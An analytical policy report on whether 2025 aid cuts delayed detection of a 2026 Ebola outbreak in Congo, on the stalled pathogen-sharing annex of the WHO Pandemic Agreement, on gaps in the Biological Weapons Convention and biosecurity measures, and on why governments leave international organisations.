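Uganda also had much more capacity before the cuts, so it could lose more without becoming unprepared. Kayiwa and colleagues, several of whom work for the health ministry whose performance they were reviewing, credit nearly two decades of experience with similar outbreaks, along with mobile laboratories, emergency stocks and trained response teams. American money had supported Ebola preparedness in Uganda for years, and the CDC still had about 100 staff there, compared with 30 in the DRC. This capacity does not disappear in the year a donor leaves, so Uganda's response may reflect the lasting effects of past aid, and it doesn't show whether the country would do as well in 2030.

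### What a sound comparison would need

Mirugwe argues that the cuts probably contributed to the delay but calls the evidence "circumstantial". He knows of no published data on which surveillance activities stopped in eastern DRC, and no formal comparison of detection before and after the cuts. Akem and Oben, Bhadelia and colleagues, and Kayiwa and colleagues all describe the delay or its context in peer-reviewed journals, but none estimates how much of the delay the cuts caused. According to Mirugwe, government evaluations had found even before the cuts that researchers rarely measured how surveillance programmes affected outbreak detection, so there is little earlier data to compare with.

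Detection delays can be compared only if they are measured from the same point in each outbreak. Mirugwe places the 2026 delay well outside the historical range, citing a median of 8 days to detect outbreaks in WHO's African region between 2017 and 2019. But the middle half of those outbreaks took between 2 and 28 days to detect, so 20 days from the first documented symptoms would be slow but not unusual. The 2026 delay is far outside the range only if it is counted from January or February, a start date that comes from genetic analysis. The older figures probably rely on recorded dates, and similar analysis might lengthen many of those delays too.

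*Infectious Disease Horizon in Emerging Infectious Diseases* (2026) proposes a consistent measure, the time from when a disease begins to spread until someone first detects it. Genetic dating can put the start of spread too late, because chains of infection that died out or that nobody sampled leave no trace in the data. The measured time to detection is then too short.

An outbreak's size when the government announces it is easier to find but harder to interpret. Think Global Health's *Charting Ebola Responses* (2026) compared the 2026 outbreak with five between 2000 and 2021 and found that none of the five was as large when announced. The 2026 outbreak had 246 suspected cases, about five times as many as the West African epidemic had when officials announced it in March 2014. But a virus can reach 246 cases sooner among mobile miners than in isolated villages. The West African outbreak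 also grew into the largest Ebola epidemic on record while USAID was fully active, which complicates the case for blaming the cuts.

Two comparisons would be more informative. The first is between the three health areas in Ituri that IRC left and the two where it stayed. If suspicious deaths went unreported for longer in the areas IRC left, and fighting was no worse there, the cuts would be a likely cause. The second is between the Ituri outbreak and the DRC's previous Ebola outbreak, in Kasaï province, which ended around December 2025, after USAID had closed. The Kasaï outbreak involved the Zaire species, which the standard tests recognise. Quick detection there would suggest that the tests mattered more than the funding cuts in Ituri, although Kasaï's distance from the fighting in the east could also explain it.

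### Was the response short of money?

Asked about detection, the State Department instead addressed response, telling Michigan Public that closing USAID had not harmed its "ability to respond to Ebola". Some evidence from the first weeks supports this claim. Within two days of the announcement, the United States had mobilised $23 million, compared with $8 million in the weeks after an outbreak in 2018, though the 2026 outbreak was already much larger. Britain, Germany and the Gates Foundation also made early pledges. Think Global Health judged the early response prompt even though detection had been late.

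By November, responders had far more laboratories and treatment beds than they started with, but the extra beds could not help patients whom nobody had found. *Six Months On, Accessing Hard-to-Reach Communities Key to Halting Ebola Outbreak* (2026), a joint statement by the UN agencies and Africa CDC, the African Union's public health agency, published by allAfrica, reports that the number of laboratories had grown from two to more than two dozen and that there were close to 2,000 treatment beds. The DRC was still recording 400 to 500 new cases a week, and two-thirds of confirmed deaths were happening outside treatment centres. Reuters' *Congo's Ebola cases exceed 12,000 as responders struggle to contain outbreak* reports that only 15 per cent of new cases were people whom health workers already knew to be at risk.

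Fighting kept health teams away from some communities, and in late November it trapped WHO staff in a maternity ward near Mongbwalu for more than 24 hours. The last large outbreak in the same region suggests that money alone is not enough. More than 2,300 people died in it, even though USAID and the CDC contributed $361 million to the Ebola response in the DRC between 2018 and 2020 and a vaccine existed for the species involved.

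A lack of money still hampered the response in places. Health workers were paid late, which caused tension and slowed their work. Médecins Sans Frontières reported that clinics without supplies had become places where people caught the disease. The United States used to be one of the largest donors to WHO's emergency fund, which was nearly empty by late May. Africa CDC alleged that early pledges had shrunk from $500 million to $290 million in a week. Its director, Jean Kaseya, called coordination between the DRC and its donors "a collective failure", according to The Rio Times' *Congo Ebola Outbreak Passes 11,500 Cases* (2026).

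None of this settles whether the cuts delayed detection, because money that arrives after an outbreak is announced cannot undo months of unnoticed spread. Late discovery is also expensive. Yeni Şafak's *Democratic Republic of Congo's confirmed Ebola cases top 12,000* (2026) reports that WHO needs $1.576 billion for the response over six months, more than six times the value of the STRIDES programme. Surveillance would not have prevented all of that cost, but it could pay for itself by shortening even a few outbreaks.

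### Why this matters for deliberate outbreaks

Health workers would probably detect a deliberate outbreak the same way as a natural one. People would fall ill, a health worker would have to recognize the illness as unusual, and a laboratory would have to identify the cause, usually before anyone knew the outbreak was deliberate. A clinic that loses its surveillance staff is therefore less able to notice either kind.

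The failure of the standard test in Ituri is a warning about deliberate outbreaks, because people preparing for one cannot assume that it will involve a disease the local laboratory expects. When the usual tests are negative and patients keep dying, health workers need a way to send samples elsewhere for testing. If the first patients were in London or New York, domestic hospitals and laboratories would do most of this work, and the aid budget would matter mainly once the disease reached poorer countries.

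## Why is the Pandemic Agreement still not in force?

The Pandemic Agreement, a treaty that WHO's member states adopted in May 2025, is not in force because governments have not agreed on its annex on Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing (PABS), and countries cannot sign the treaty until they do. The annex would set the rules for an exchange in which countries share samples and genetic data from new viruses, which others need to make tests and vaccines, and drug companies share what they make from them. Most of the delay comes from a dispute over fair shares that had already stalled the talks before the aid cuts of 2025. The cuts may have made a compromise harder to fund, and new American health agreements could weaken the system once it exists.

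### The bargain

Article 12 of the treaty, in the text that WHO (2025) published, outlines the exchange:

1. A country that finds a pathogen with pandemic potential quickly shares samples and the genetic sequence, which scientists use to design tests and vaccines.
2. Manufacturers that take part in the system sign legally binding contracts with WHO.
3. In a pandemic emergency, each of them gives WHO rapid access to a target of 20 per cent of the vaccines, treatments and tests it is producing against that pathogen. It donates at least 10 per cent of its production and reserves the rest of the share for WHO at affordable prices.
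4. The products go where health risk and need are greatest, with particular attention to developing countries.

A company making 50 million doses a month would therefore aim to set aside 10 million for WHO, at least 5 million of them free. The donation is a fixed minimum, but Article 12 allows flexibility on the rest, depending on the manufacturer's nature and capacity. A footnote leaves the definition of participating manufacturers to the annex. The South Centre (2025), a think tank run by developing countries, lists a proposal to include universities, non-profits and state-owned producers as well as companies.

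The 20 per cent target also applies only in a pandemic emergency, a higher alert level than the international emergency that WHO declared over Ebola in May 2026. For an international emergency, Article 12 requires only that the annex include "options" for access to products. Even if the treaty had been in force in 2026, Article 12 alone would not have entitled the DRC to a fixed share of any Ebola vaccine or treatment.

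Even after the annex is adopted, the treaty will take effect only thirty days after the sixtieth government ratifies it. Until then, the resolution that adopted the treaty merely urges governments to follow it voluntarily if a pandemic begins.

### Missed deadlines

| Date | Treaty talks | Aid and American policy |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Governments create a negotiating body and ask it to finish by May 2024 | Britain lowers its aid from 0.7 to 0.5 per cent of GNI |
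| May 2024 | Negotiators miss the deadline and get more time | |
| January–February 2025 | Talks continue | The United States freezes aid and Britain announces a further cut |
| April–May 2025 | Negotiators agree on the treaty without the annex, and WHO's members adopt it | |
| December 2025 | The draft annex has grown from 7 pages to 37 | Kenya signs the first of the new American health agreements |
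| May 2026 | Negotiators miss the deadline for the annex | |
| July 2026 | African and European delegations present rival models | |
| November 2026 | The ninth round ends without an agreed annex | 36 countries have signed American agreements |

In committee, 124 countries voted for the treaty, none voted against and 11 abstained, according to CIDRAP's *World Health Assembly adopts Pandemic Agreement, ups funding for WHO*. The World Health Assembly, the yearly meeting of WHO's members, adopted it the next day. The committee margin was probably so wide because governments had postponed the hardest part. Morich (2026), in *Pandemic Agreement on Hold*, notes that governments rarely adopt a treaty and then keep it closed for signature until they finish an annex.

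Negotiators had used careful wording to settle another dispute in April 2025, when the last open question was whether companies should have to share the know-how for making medicines. Some countries wanted sharing to be strictly voluntary and others wanted stronger obligations, according to the June issue of *Governing Pandemics Snapshot* (2025). The final text calls for transfers "as mutually agreed", which a footnote defines as willingly undertaken. PABS is harder to settle this way because the system cannot run until someone decides who signs which contract, and when.

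Work on the annex went slowly from the start. A six-person panel released a seven-page draft in October 2025, but delegations spent the next two meetings restoring language they thought it had left out. By January 2026 the only notable progress was on the definition of a pathogen with pandemic potential. In May the Assembly extended the talks by up to a year and allowed for a special session if negotiators finished early.

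Governments did not agree on the annex in the round that ended on 13 November, although Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026) reports that delegates claimed significant progress, including on legally binding benefits. They will hold three more sessions between January and March. Governments now aim to have the annex ready for the Assembly of May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

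### What the negotiators disagree about

Morich counts about 100 low- and middle-income countries that want guaranteed benefits in return for samples. The leading blocs are the Africa Group and the Group for Equity, which includes Indonesia and countries from several regions. The European Union and other rich countries want scientists and companies to have open access to sequences. They prefer flexible commitments because they fear that rigid ones would hinder research and discourage investment.

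The blocs disagree most sharply about when a company should sign its contract with WHO. Developing countries want companies to sign before they receive a sample or sequence. A company that already has the sequence has little reason to promise anything, and once it has made a vaccine, it may also hold patents on it. Rodrigues and Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHA79*, report that India, Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and many others made versions of this demand at the May 2026 Assembly. They were writing for Third World Network, a campaign group that favours the developing countries' position, but the national statements they quote are consistent with other accounts.

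The two models that delegations presented in July 2026 deal with this differently. In the African "federated" model, as described in Cullinan's *Pandemic Talks* (2026), each country or region keeps its own samples and data. A user registers once with a central catalogue, which sends each request to whoever holds the data. A manufacturer must accept the holder's terms and sign a benefit-sharing contract with WHO before it gets any results. Users can analyse the data where it is stored but cannot take it away.

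The European "hybrid" model also includes legally binding obligations, but they depend on the type of user and on whether there is an emergency. It leaves countries free to share pathogens outside the WHO system on terms they negotiate themselves (Cullinan, *Pandemic Talks Consider Two Opposing Models for Pathogen Sharing*, 2026). Supporters argue that this reflects how scientists already work. Scientists use GenBank, which anyone can search without registering, GISAID, which restricts access, and newer databases that offer a choice between open and restricted access. Critics reply that a company could take a sequence from an open database and owe nothing.

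Both sides can cite Article 12, because it requires the annex to address "traceability measures and open access to data" together. Traceability means being able to follow a sequence from the country that supplied it to the product a company makes from it, which is difficult if users are anonymous.

Speed is the best argument for open databases. In response, the African proposal cites a European genetic data project spanning 22 countries that handles queries in about 5 to 30 minutes. But that is only the computer's response time, and a government could cause a longer delay by adding its own conditions or not replying.

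Knowledge Ecology International (KEI), which campaigns for access to medicines, thinks both sides are attaching the obligation to the wrong thing. Companies will often be able to get a sequence elsewhere, so a contract that applies only to users of the WHO system gives them a reason to avoid that system. KEI would instead have governments require a contract with WHO from any company that wants to register or sell a pandemic product. Companies could then not escape the obligation by getting the sequence elsewhere. However, poorer countries would have to rely on governments with large markets to pass and enforce the rule, and they distrust those governments' promises. Pakistan responds to the claim that sequences will be available anyway by saying that availability "somewhere" is not the same as lawful and traceable access (Cullinan, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex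 Talks*, 2026).

Negotiators also disagree about which pathogens the system should cover. They broadly accept using both a list and a risk assessment for new pathogens. But most rich countries want the definition to say "including" these, which would leave room for other pathogens, while many developing countries want "comprised of", which would limit the system to them. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) cites a delegate who said some rich countries wanted access to pathogens that cause international emergencies but would not promise products during those emergencies. If so, a country with an Ebola outbreak would have to share the virus without being able to count on a vaccine in return.

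Morich, in Health Policy Watch's *Despite Delays, Negotiations Over Critical PABS Annex to WHO Pandemic Treaty*, reports limited acceptance, particularly from the European Union, of extending some benefits to emergencies short of a pandemic.

Countries also disagree about how soon they should have to report a pathogen with pandemic potential. Many, particularly rich ones, want a country to notify WHO within 24 hours of identifying one. Others want a national risk assessment first, arguing that some new viruses found in remote animal populations pose no immediate danger to people. The European Union worries that a government could use this assessment to avoid reporting.

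### American agreements outside the treaty

The United States, which has left WHO, is seeking pathogen samples through the bilateral agreements that now provide much of its health aid. KFF's *America First MOU Bilateral Global Health Agreements* (2026) describes them as five-year plans under a September 2025 strategy. By 19 November 2026, 36 countries had signed, according to Think Global Health's *Tracking the America First Bilateral Health Agreements*. Kenya, the first to sign, is due to receive $1.6 billion over five years for work on HIV, malaria, polio and other health problems.

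*Washington lines up slew of health deals* (Nyabiage, 2026) reports that signatories must send the United States samples and sequences from potential outbreaks within five days of detection. But the terms vary, and many are not public. Nigeria's main agreement refers to a future specimen agreement, and Kenya's allows for one. JURIST's *HRW*, a summary of a Human Rights Watch review of seven African agreements, reports that a country's funding can change if it fails to meet the data and specimen terms and does not correct the failure.

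Governments get little in return for the samples themselves. Public Citizen's *Trump Pathogen Agreements* (2026), a review by an American consumer group, examined seven specimen-sharing agreements and found that they have weak language on sharing benefits and let the American government pass samples to companies of its choosing. The aid attached to the wider agreements is also shrinking. Public Citizen calculates that American funding to 18 of the signatories will fall by 59 per cent, or about $2 billion, by 2030.

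This is the opposite of what the bargaining route predicts. The United States cut its aid and then persuaded dozens of governments to accept new conditions on what remained. A government that depends on American HIV medicine may concede more when it fears losing the remaining aid. But the United States did not always get what it wanted. The Center for Global Development (2026) reports that Zimbabwe and Ghana withdrew from negotiations over data and specimen sharing, and that a dispute over access to mining reportedly stalled talks with Zambia. Zambia signed on 8 October 2026, according to Public Citizen's *U.S. Bilateral Health Agreements*. Two days earlier, *Zambia to sign revised U.S. health deal* (Zimba, 2026) reported that the revised agreement would omit both patient data and specimens.

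A week after Kenya's government signed its agreement, the High Court in Nairobi suspended it until a full hearing, following challenges over data privacy and a clause granting 25 years of access. As in Putnam's account, the international deal also needed domestic approval.

Poorer countries that sign the agreements can still have reason to join PABS, because the agreements offer health funding now and PABS offers a share of vaccines in a future pandemic. Unless an agreement forbids it, a laboratory can send the same virus to both the United States and WHO. But some experts whom Morich cites fear that dependence on the United States will limit countries' freedom to share data with WHO or regional networks. That could happen if an agreement restricts what a government does with its samples, or if officials hesitate to offend their largest donor.

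Signing agreements with the United States has not visibly softened African demands so far. Nigeria had already signed one when it insisted at the May 2026 Assembly that benefit-sharing obligations be binding and enforceable. In July the Africa Group united behind the federated model, which is stricter than anything in the American agreements. But these are negotiating positions, and governments may act differently when they decide whether to ratify.

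The larger risk is that companies will have less reason to join. PABS depends on manufacturers wanting samples enough to promise products in return. If American companies can get the samples from their own government, they have less reason to sign a contract with WHO, and the sequences may spread from the United States to companies elsewhere. If companies making half of the world's vaccines stayed out and all the others met the 20 per cent target, WHO would receive only 10 per cent of world output, with as little as 5 per cent free. Developing countries would then get less in return for sharing, and so have less reason to join.

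### Aid cuts or an older quarrel?

The dates make it unlikely that the aid cuts caused most of the delay. The Global Health Centre (2022), a research centre in Geneva, was already describing the sharing of pathogens and benefits (PABS) as one of the most challenging issues in preventing or managing pandemics. Negotiators missed their first deadline eight months before the American aid freeze. In January 2025, the month of the freeze, *Governing Pandemics Snapshot* (2025) identified PABS as the roadblock in the talks. Governments agreed on the rest of the treaty that spring, while the United States was closing aid programmes and after Britain had announced its cut.

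The grievance behind the dispute comes from COVID-19, when rich countries hoarded scarce vaccines while poorer ones waited. The treaty's preamble expresses deep concern about unequal access to health products during the pandemic. According to the Geneva Graduate Institute's *Pandemic Agreement's Unfinished Chapter* (2026), scientists used to share samples and data relatively openly, but the "bitter memory" of unequal access has changed what many countries ask for. At the 2026 Assembly, Burkina Faso's delegate argued that COVID-19 had exposed the limits of voluntary commitments, and South Africa's delegate argued that charity is not equity.

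More aid would not settle this complaint. Aid can pay for clinics and laboratories, but in a shortage it cannot buy vaccines that other governments have already reserved. Poorer countries want a legal claim on part of the supply. Rich countries could grant or refuse that claim whatever the size of their aid budgets.

Countries that do not rely on aid make the same demand. The United Arab Emirates, which increased the aid it gives by more than half in 2025, wants clear and legally binding measures. Qatar opposes any agreement that does not guarantee benefits, and China wants rules that change a system it considers inequitable. This suggests that losing aid is not the main reason for the demand.

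There is also little sign that the countries losing aid raised their demands. The Africa Group originally wanted companies to donate at least 20 per cent of their production even in emergencies short of a pandemic, and at one point it offered to accept 15 per cent, according to Third World Network. It ended up with the clause about options. It now insists on contracts partly to make sure that companies deliver what remains.

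Still, the cuts may be prolonging the talks by making a compromise harder to reach. In July Algeria, speaking for the African countries, asked for money and technical support for national laboratories. The treaty also envisages annual payments, but nobody has settled their size, and negotiators had not seriously discussed financing by January 2026. Funding for poorer countries helped bring them into the Montreal Protocol. Britain, however, plans to stop supporting the Pandemic Fund, which pays for national laboratories. There is no documented case of a donor withdrawing an offer from the PABS negotiations for lack of money.

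Britain also kept taking part in the talks while it cut aid. A British official, Matthew Harpur, co-chaired the talks until July 2026, and they stayed deadlocked throughout. This suggests that a lack of participation did not cause the deadlock, although a co-chair is supposed to be neutral and cannot offer his government's money.

The effect of American absence is harder to judge. The United States has large drug companies, so its negotiators might well have sided with the Europeans against early contracts. The American withdrawal may have removed an opponent of binding rules, while making it less certain that American companies would follow them. False claims about the treaty may affect whether countries ratify it, but the negotiators in Geneva are arguing about its actual terms.

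Both sides can also tolerate delay for now. Without an annex, scientists can still post sequences in open databases, and companies can use them and owe nothing in return. This arrangement suits rich countries better than poor ones. Developing countries can threaten to stop sharing, but a country that withholds a virus also delays the tests and treatments its own people need. In September 2026, a few delegations told Ramakrishnan that, given the stakes, there was no reason to rush.

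## Who guards against deliberate biological threats?

The Pandemic Agreement deals mainly with outbreaks once they have begun and does little to stop anyone from starting one on purpose. That job falls to the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), a treaty in force since 1975, and to a patchwork of national rules and voluntary safeguards run by scientists and companies. The treaty has no inspectors and a tiny staff. Both weaknesses are much older than the aid cuts, but rivalry between governments has made them harder to fix. Since 2025, US domestic policy has also weakened some of the protections outside the treaty.

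### What the treaty bans

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or transfer biological weapons. Nearly every country has joined. Kiribati became the 189th member in May 2025, according to CBW Events (2025).

CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) explains that the treaty prohibits all relevant items unless they are held for a permitted purpose, in types and quantities that fit that purpose. A laboratory may grow a dangerous bacterium to test a vaccine, but a government that keeps far more of it than vaccine work could use is breaking the treaty. Because the ban depends on purpose, it also covers organisms that nobody has yet discovered or designed. But cheating is hard to prove, because an inspector who finds the bacterium must still establish what it is for.

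### Why there are no inspectors

Unlike the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons, the BWC has no international inspectors. In the 1990s, its members began negotiating a protocol that would have required them to declare relevant sites and accept visits. The Bush administration rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that the visits would not catch cheats and would expose the secrets of American drug companies and biodefence laboratories. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, says that talks on verification have largely stagnated since then and that the treaty functions like "a gentleman's agreement with diplomatic trappings".

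The American objection has some merit, since a small secret programme could look much like ordinary medical research. But the Soviet Union ran a very large weapons programme for years after joining the treaty, and that would have been harder to hide from regular visitors.

In CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), Guthrie points out that biological weapons have not become widespread in the way many commentators feared, and he gives the treaty much of the credit. The treaty's contribution is hard to check, because governments may also have avoided these weapons for military reasons.

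### Four staff, and meetings that depend on the bank balance

The treaty's office, the Implementation Support Unit, started with three staff after 2006 and grew to four after 2022. It receives no UN funds. According to the BioWeapons Prevention Project (2023), members pay for it through their dues and must renew its mandate at each review conference, held about every five years to assess the treaty.

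Unpaid dues have threatened even this small operation. In March 2017, Russia, Britain and the United States, the treaty's depositaries, jointly warned other members that the money would cover staff contracts only until the end of April (The Trench's *Pay up in the name of BW disarmament* (2017)). Members owed almost $190,000 at the time (The Trench's *Pay up in the name of BW disarmament (2)*), and new UN rules allowed meetings and contract renewals only if the money was already in the bank. The debt was less than half of what the State Department now proposes to charge a large country for one year's help with disease surveillance.

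That crisis came eight years before the 2025 cuts. Guthrie, writing about the 2026 meetings, blames the lost time on a few delegations rather than on unpaid dues. Still, a large member could force the office to close by no longer paying its dues, without leaving the treaty.

Aid matters more directly to Article X of the treaty, which obliges members to help one another use biology for peaceful purposes. *BWC Article X* (2025) finds that, without a protocol, each state decides for itself what this obligation covers and what counts as complying. Members are now negotiating a trust fund to support such help. According to India, the fund was originally going to be financed from compulsory dues, but negotiators switched to voluntary contributions to win consensus. The fund will therefore depend on what donors choose to give, and many donors are cutting aid.

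So far, however, the main threat to the fund has been political. The European Union, which is not a member of the treaty, has given more than €14 million to support it since 2006, mostly for work in developing countries, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. In August 2026 the United States opposed wording that would let non-members contribute to the fund. Every other delegation that spoke wanted a wider pool of donors, and the Netherlands said it would probably not give money if the EU could not. Guthrie thought the objection reflected a change in American policy, but the delegation did not make its concerns clear. Despite its aid cuts, Britain helped pay for 33 experts from developing countries to attend the August session.

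### Four years of negotiation, with five days left

In 2022 the members agreed to discuss verification again, for the first time in 21 years. They created a working group with 60 days of meetings over four years and asked it to propose improvements in seven areas, including verification, scientific advice and help for poorer members. They hoped it would finish by the end of 2025, but it missed that date, and its last session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026.

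The group had agreed on about 75 per cent of its draft report by the end of its February session, and on 93.5 per cent by the end of August, counting paragraphs that members had accepted only informally. These percentages overstate how close it is to a deal. Agreement on single paragraphs does not bind anyone if members reject the whole report, and the remaining text covers the hardest disputes:

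- Trade. Exporting countries want to keep the right to refuse sales that might contribute to a weapon, while some importing countries want to be able to challenge refusals. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), from the American non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, describes this issue as deeply contested. Members have argued about it for decades.
- Decisions between review conferences. Some members want the annual meeting to take decisions, so that one failed conference does not block everything for five years. Others want to reserve this power for the review conference.
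- Verification. Some members say that only legally binding measures can work, and others would combine binding and voluntary ones. In February the United States proposed limiting the discussion to the articles that ban weapons and require their destruction. Many delegations wanted a wider scope, and some of them wanted it to include the help that Article X promises.

The group works by consensus, so one government can block a decision. Guthrie names Russia and Iran as the two that had raised objections in recent sessions, and reports that their ministers met a week before the August session and promised closer cooperation on the BWC. But in August the United States was the only delegation that would not join a consensus on wording about the geographical and gender balance of the treaty's scientific advisers.

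Russia has also blocked the annual meetings. According to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025), disputes over the role of observers had limited these meetings to procedural matters since 2022. The 2025 meeting was scheduled for three days but closed on the first, after Russia raised the same objections as in the previous two years (CBW Events' *A brief Meeting of States Parties and a chance for more consultations* (2025)). It still set the dates of the next meeting, 14 to 16 December 2026, so that meeting could also set the dates of the review conference due in 2027 despite Russian objections.

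Even a successful December session would not produce inspectors. Members broadly agree that the review conference should create another group to discuss compliance and verification. It could also set up a scientific advisory body, which matters because biology changes much faster than the treaty. If the session fails, Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, fears that the process will collapse and years of work will be wasted. A few delegates already wonder whether a different forum would work better. Guthrie thinks the obvious choice would be the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons. It has no equivalent of Article X, so the move would avoid the quarrel over help for poorer countries by omitting that help.

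### What came of the AI verification proposal

On 23 September 2025, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the BWC by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". This surprised many observers of the treaty because the United States had resisted verification for 24 years.

Very little came of Trump's plan. In The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), a blogger who has attended the treaty's meetings for 29 years notes that Trump spent less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech on it, and that the government published no document explaining it. The American delegation submitted no working paper on the plan to the December 2025 session. It held a lunchtime event instead, and the flyer, UNODA's *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), listed "What exactly is AI?" among the questions for discussion. Thomas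 DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, suggested that AI could help countries fill in their voluntary reports to one another, flag worrying research and improve the screening of DNA orders. On verification, he said only that AI could "possibly support eventual verification measures", and he did not mention AI in his closing remarks on the subject.

Guthrie interpreted the American official's presence more generously, as a sign of high-level political attention, since US officials of that rank rarely attend these meetings. The United States also took part in the 2026 verification discussions, but in August it was still raising questions about legally binding measures.

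Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* argues that AI could help members collect and compare information but cannot create a verification regime they have not agreed to. Software can find contradictions in what governments report, or between those reports and published research. But a government with a secret programme would leave it out of its report, so inspectors would still need the right to visit sites.

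### Protection that does not need a treaty

Lewis (2026) writes in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons* that calls for an international agreement to control the use of AI to make biological weapons are "disconnected from reality". If he is right, protection will depend on measures that governments, companies and scientists can take without such an agreement. Four such measures already exist, and rivalry has affected them to different degrees.

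Laboratories routinely order custom-made DNA from specialist companies. Many of these companies compare each order with the sequences of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. Members of an industry group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, have done this voluntarily since 2009. A buyer refused by one supplier can turn to another that doesn't screen, so for screening to work, nearly all suppliers have to take part, wherever they are based. Screening also costs money, which puts careful companies at a disadvantage unless governments require it of everyone.

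In 2024 the United States adopted a framework that required researchers with federal funding to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders. Britain published voluntary guidance the same year. In May 2025 Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the American framework within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. His order called for stronger enforcement, so opposition to screening does not explain the delay, and neither does rivalry with China.

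A shortage of staff might undermine coordination on biological threats. The White House had about 30 biosecurity specialists at the end of the Biden administration. By August 2026 it relied on a handful of people, including a junior fellow without access to classified information and a part-time employee of a research organisation, according to UNN's *Trump administration fears that AI could facilitate the creation of biological weapons* (2026), which relays a Washington Post report.

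Rivalry is easier to see in the rules on high-risk research, such as experiments that make a pathogen more infectious. Every country with advanced laboratories needs such rules, because an accident in one could spread to all. The BWC does not supply them, since it permits risky research that has a peaceful purpose. The same order of May 2025 ended American funding for such experiments in China and Iran and paused it elsewhere until a new policy was ready. Trump told the UN that "reckless experiments overseas" had caused the COVID-19 pandemic, a claim scientists still dispute. Ending the grants also means that the United States can no longer use them to set safety conditions on this work.

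The dispute has also reached Geneva, where the United States proposed in August 2026 that the working group delete its reference to the Tianjin guidelines. Chinese and American institutions helped write these guidelines in 2021 to advise on codes of conduct for scientists. China had already agreed to weaken the wording from "endorse" to "acknowledge" and refused to weaken it further. The guidelines are not binding, and they might have been one of the easier things for the two governments to agree on.

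Scientists have done better on their own on mirror life, a hypothetical form of life built from mirror images of the molecules that living things use. In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, published in *Science* in December 2024, Kate Adamala, who had been working towards a mirror cell herself, and 37 other scientists warned that mirror bacteria might escape the defences of people, animals and plants. They recommended that nobody create such bacteria without strong evidence that they would be safe. The signatories included researchers based in China, the United States, India, Brazil, Japan and Europe, so rivalry between countries did not prevent a common position.

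Restraint was probably easier here because the technology is thought to be at least a decade away, few companies would lose money by waiting, and few laboratories could attempt the work. If the work becomes cheaper or more profitable, a recommendation may not be enough.

The AI companies' safeguards are the newest of the four. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous biological requests and run separate systems that detect and block them. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI applied stricter safeguards because they could no longer rule out that their newest models would help people with little training. Experts cited by UNN still see a significant barrier between digital tools and real biological work.

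These safeguards need every developer of highly capable models to take part, including those who let anyone download their models and so cannot supervise how they are used. Competition discourages such safeguards, because refusals also frustrate legitimate scientists, who may prefer a company with looser rules. Governments have been slow to step in. The Trump administration at first focused on removing obstacles to AI, and began to favour some control over unreleased systems only after new models proved able to hack computer networks. OpenAI has briefed the White House and about six federal agencies on biological threats, but the White House now has few specialists to judge what a company tells it.

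### Which weaknesses are new?

| | Before 2025 | Since 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections under the BWC | None; negotiations ended in 2001 | None; members broadly agree to set up a group to discuss them |
| Annual meetings | Russia's objections had reduced them to procedure | The 2025 meeting lasted one day |
| Treaty office | Four staff; nearly ran out of money in 2017 | The draft report would expand its role, with staff numbers left blank |
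| American screening of DNA orders | Framework adopted in 2024 | Under revision, past its deadline |
| White House biosecurity team | About 30 people | A handful |

Recent fragmentation did not cause the treaty's main defect. The protocol failed in 2001, when relations between the great powers were much better than they are now, and it was rejected by the United States, then the world's largest aid donor. Russia's obstruction followed its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and its accusations about laboratories there have fed the dispute. This obstruction had disrupted two annual meetings before the American aid freeze. Negotiators agreed on much of the working group's text in 2026, after the cuts, which suggests that the cuts did little harm to the talks.

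Most of the changes that date from 2025 are American, and none of them required cutting the aid budget. A government that cut aid could still keep its biosecurity staff, and restoring aid would not stop it from rejecting European money for the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC).

Aid cuts would matter more if the talks succeeded. Under the draft report, voluntary contributions would pay for setting up new databases and for the Article X fund, while members' dues would cover running costs. The United Nations' *Secretary-General Welcomes Outcome Document for Biological Weapons Convention’s Ninth Review Conference* called the office "modestly reinforced" by the 2022 increase from three staff to four. A larger office would need more money from governments that are reducing their spending abroad. Developing countries that accepted voluntary funding as a compromise would soon see whether the money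 arrived.

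## Does nationalism make governments leave international bodies?

The historical evidence that nationalism makes governments leave international bodies is weak, although many people blame it for departures such as the United States' exit from WHO. Governments have usually left because they wanted something the other members would not give them, and most nationalist governments have stayed. Nationalism may explain more about the American exit, because the United States has tried to leave WHO only under President Trump. Governments can also stall cooperation without leaving, as Russia has done for years in the Biological Weapons Convention.

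### A century of exits

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026) give the fullest count of exits from international organisations in *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations*. They searched news reports and archives for every case since 1914 in which a country left a formal international organisation or the other members suspended it. They define a formal organisation as one with a treaty, at least three member states, a secretariat and regular meetings. They found 488 exits, including 387 withdrawals by 2022. That is three or four withdrawals a year across 198 countries and 534 organisations, and the rate has not risen in recent years.

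They then tested what made countries more likely to leave. Countries left more often when their preferred policies had moved away from those of other members, when their power was declining, or when an economically or politically powerful member had already left. Nationalist and populist governments were not consistently more likely to leave. The pair had found the same for nationalism in earlier work on about 200 withdrawals since 1945.

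One explanation is that leaving is usually a bargaining move. A government that cannot change an organisation from inside threatens to leave, and the other members may make concessions to keep it. In 2018 Trump threatened to leave the Universal Postal Union, which sets the rules for international mail, won lower costs for the United States and withdrew the threat. By some calculations, governments do not carry out about 90 per cent of their threats to leave. The theory also explains why declining countries leave more often, since they expect to have less bargaining power later.

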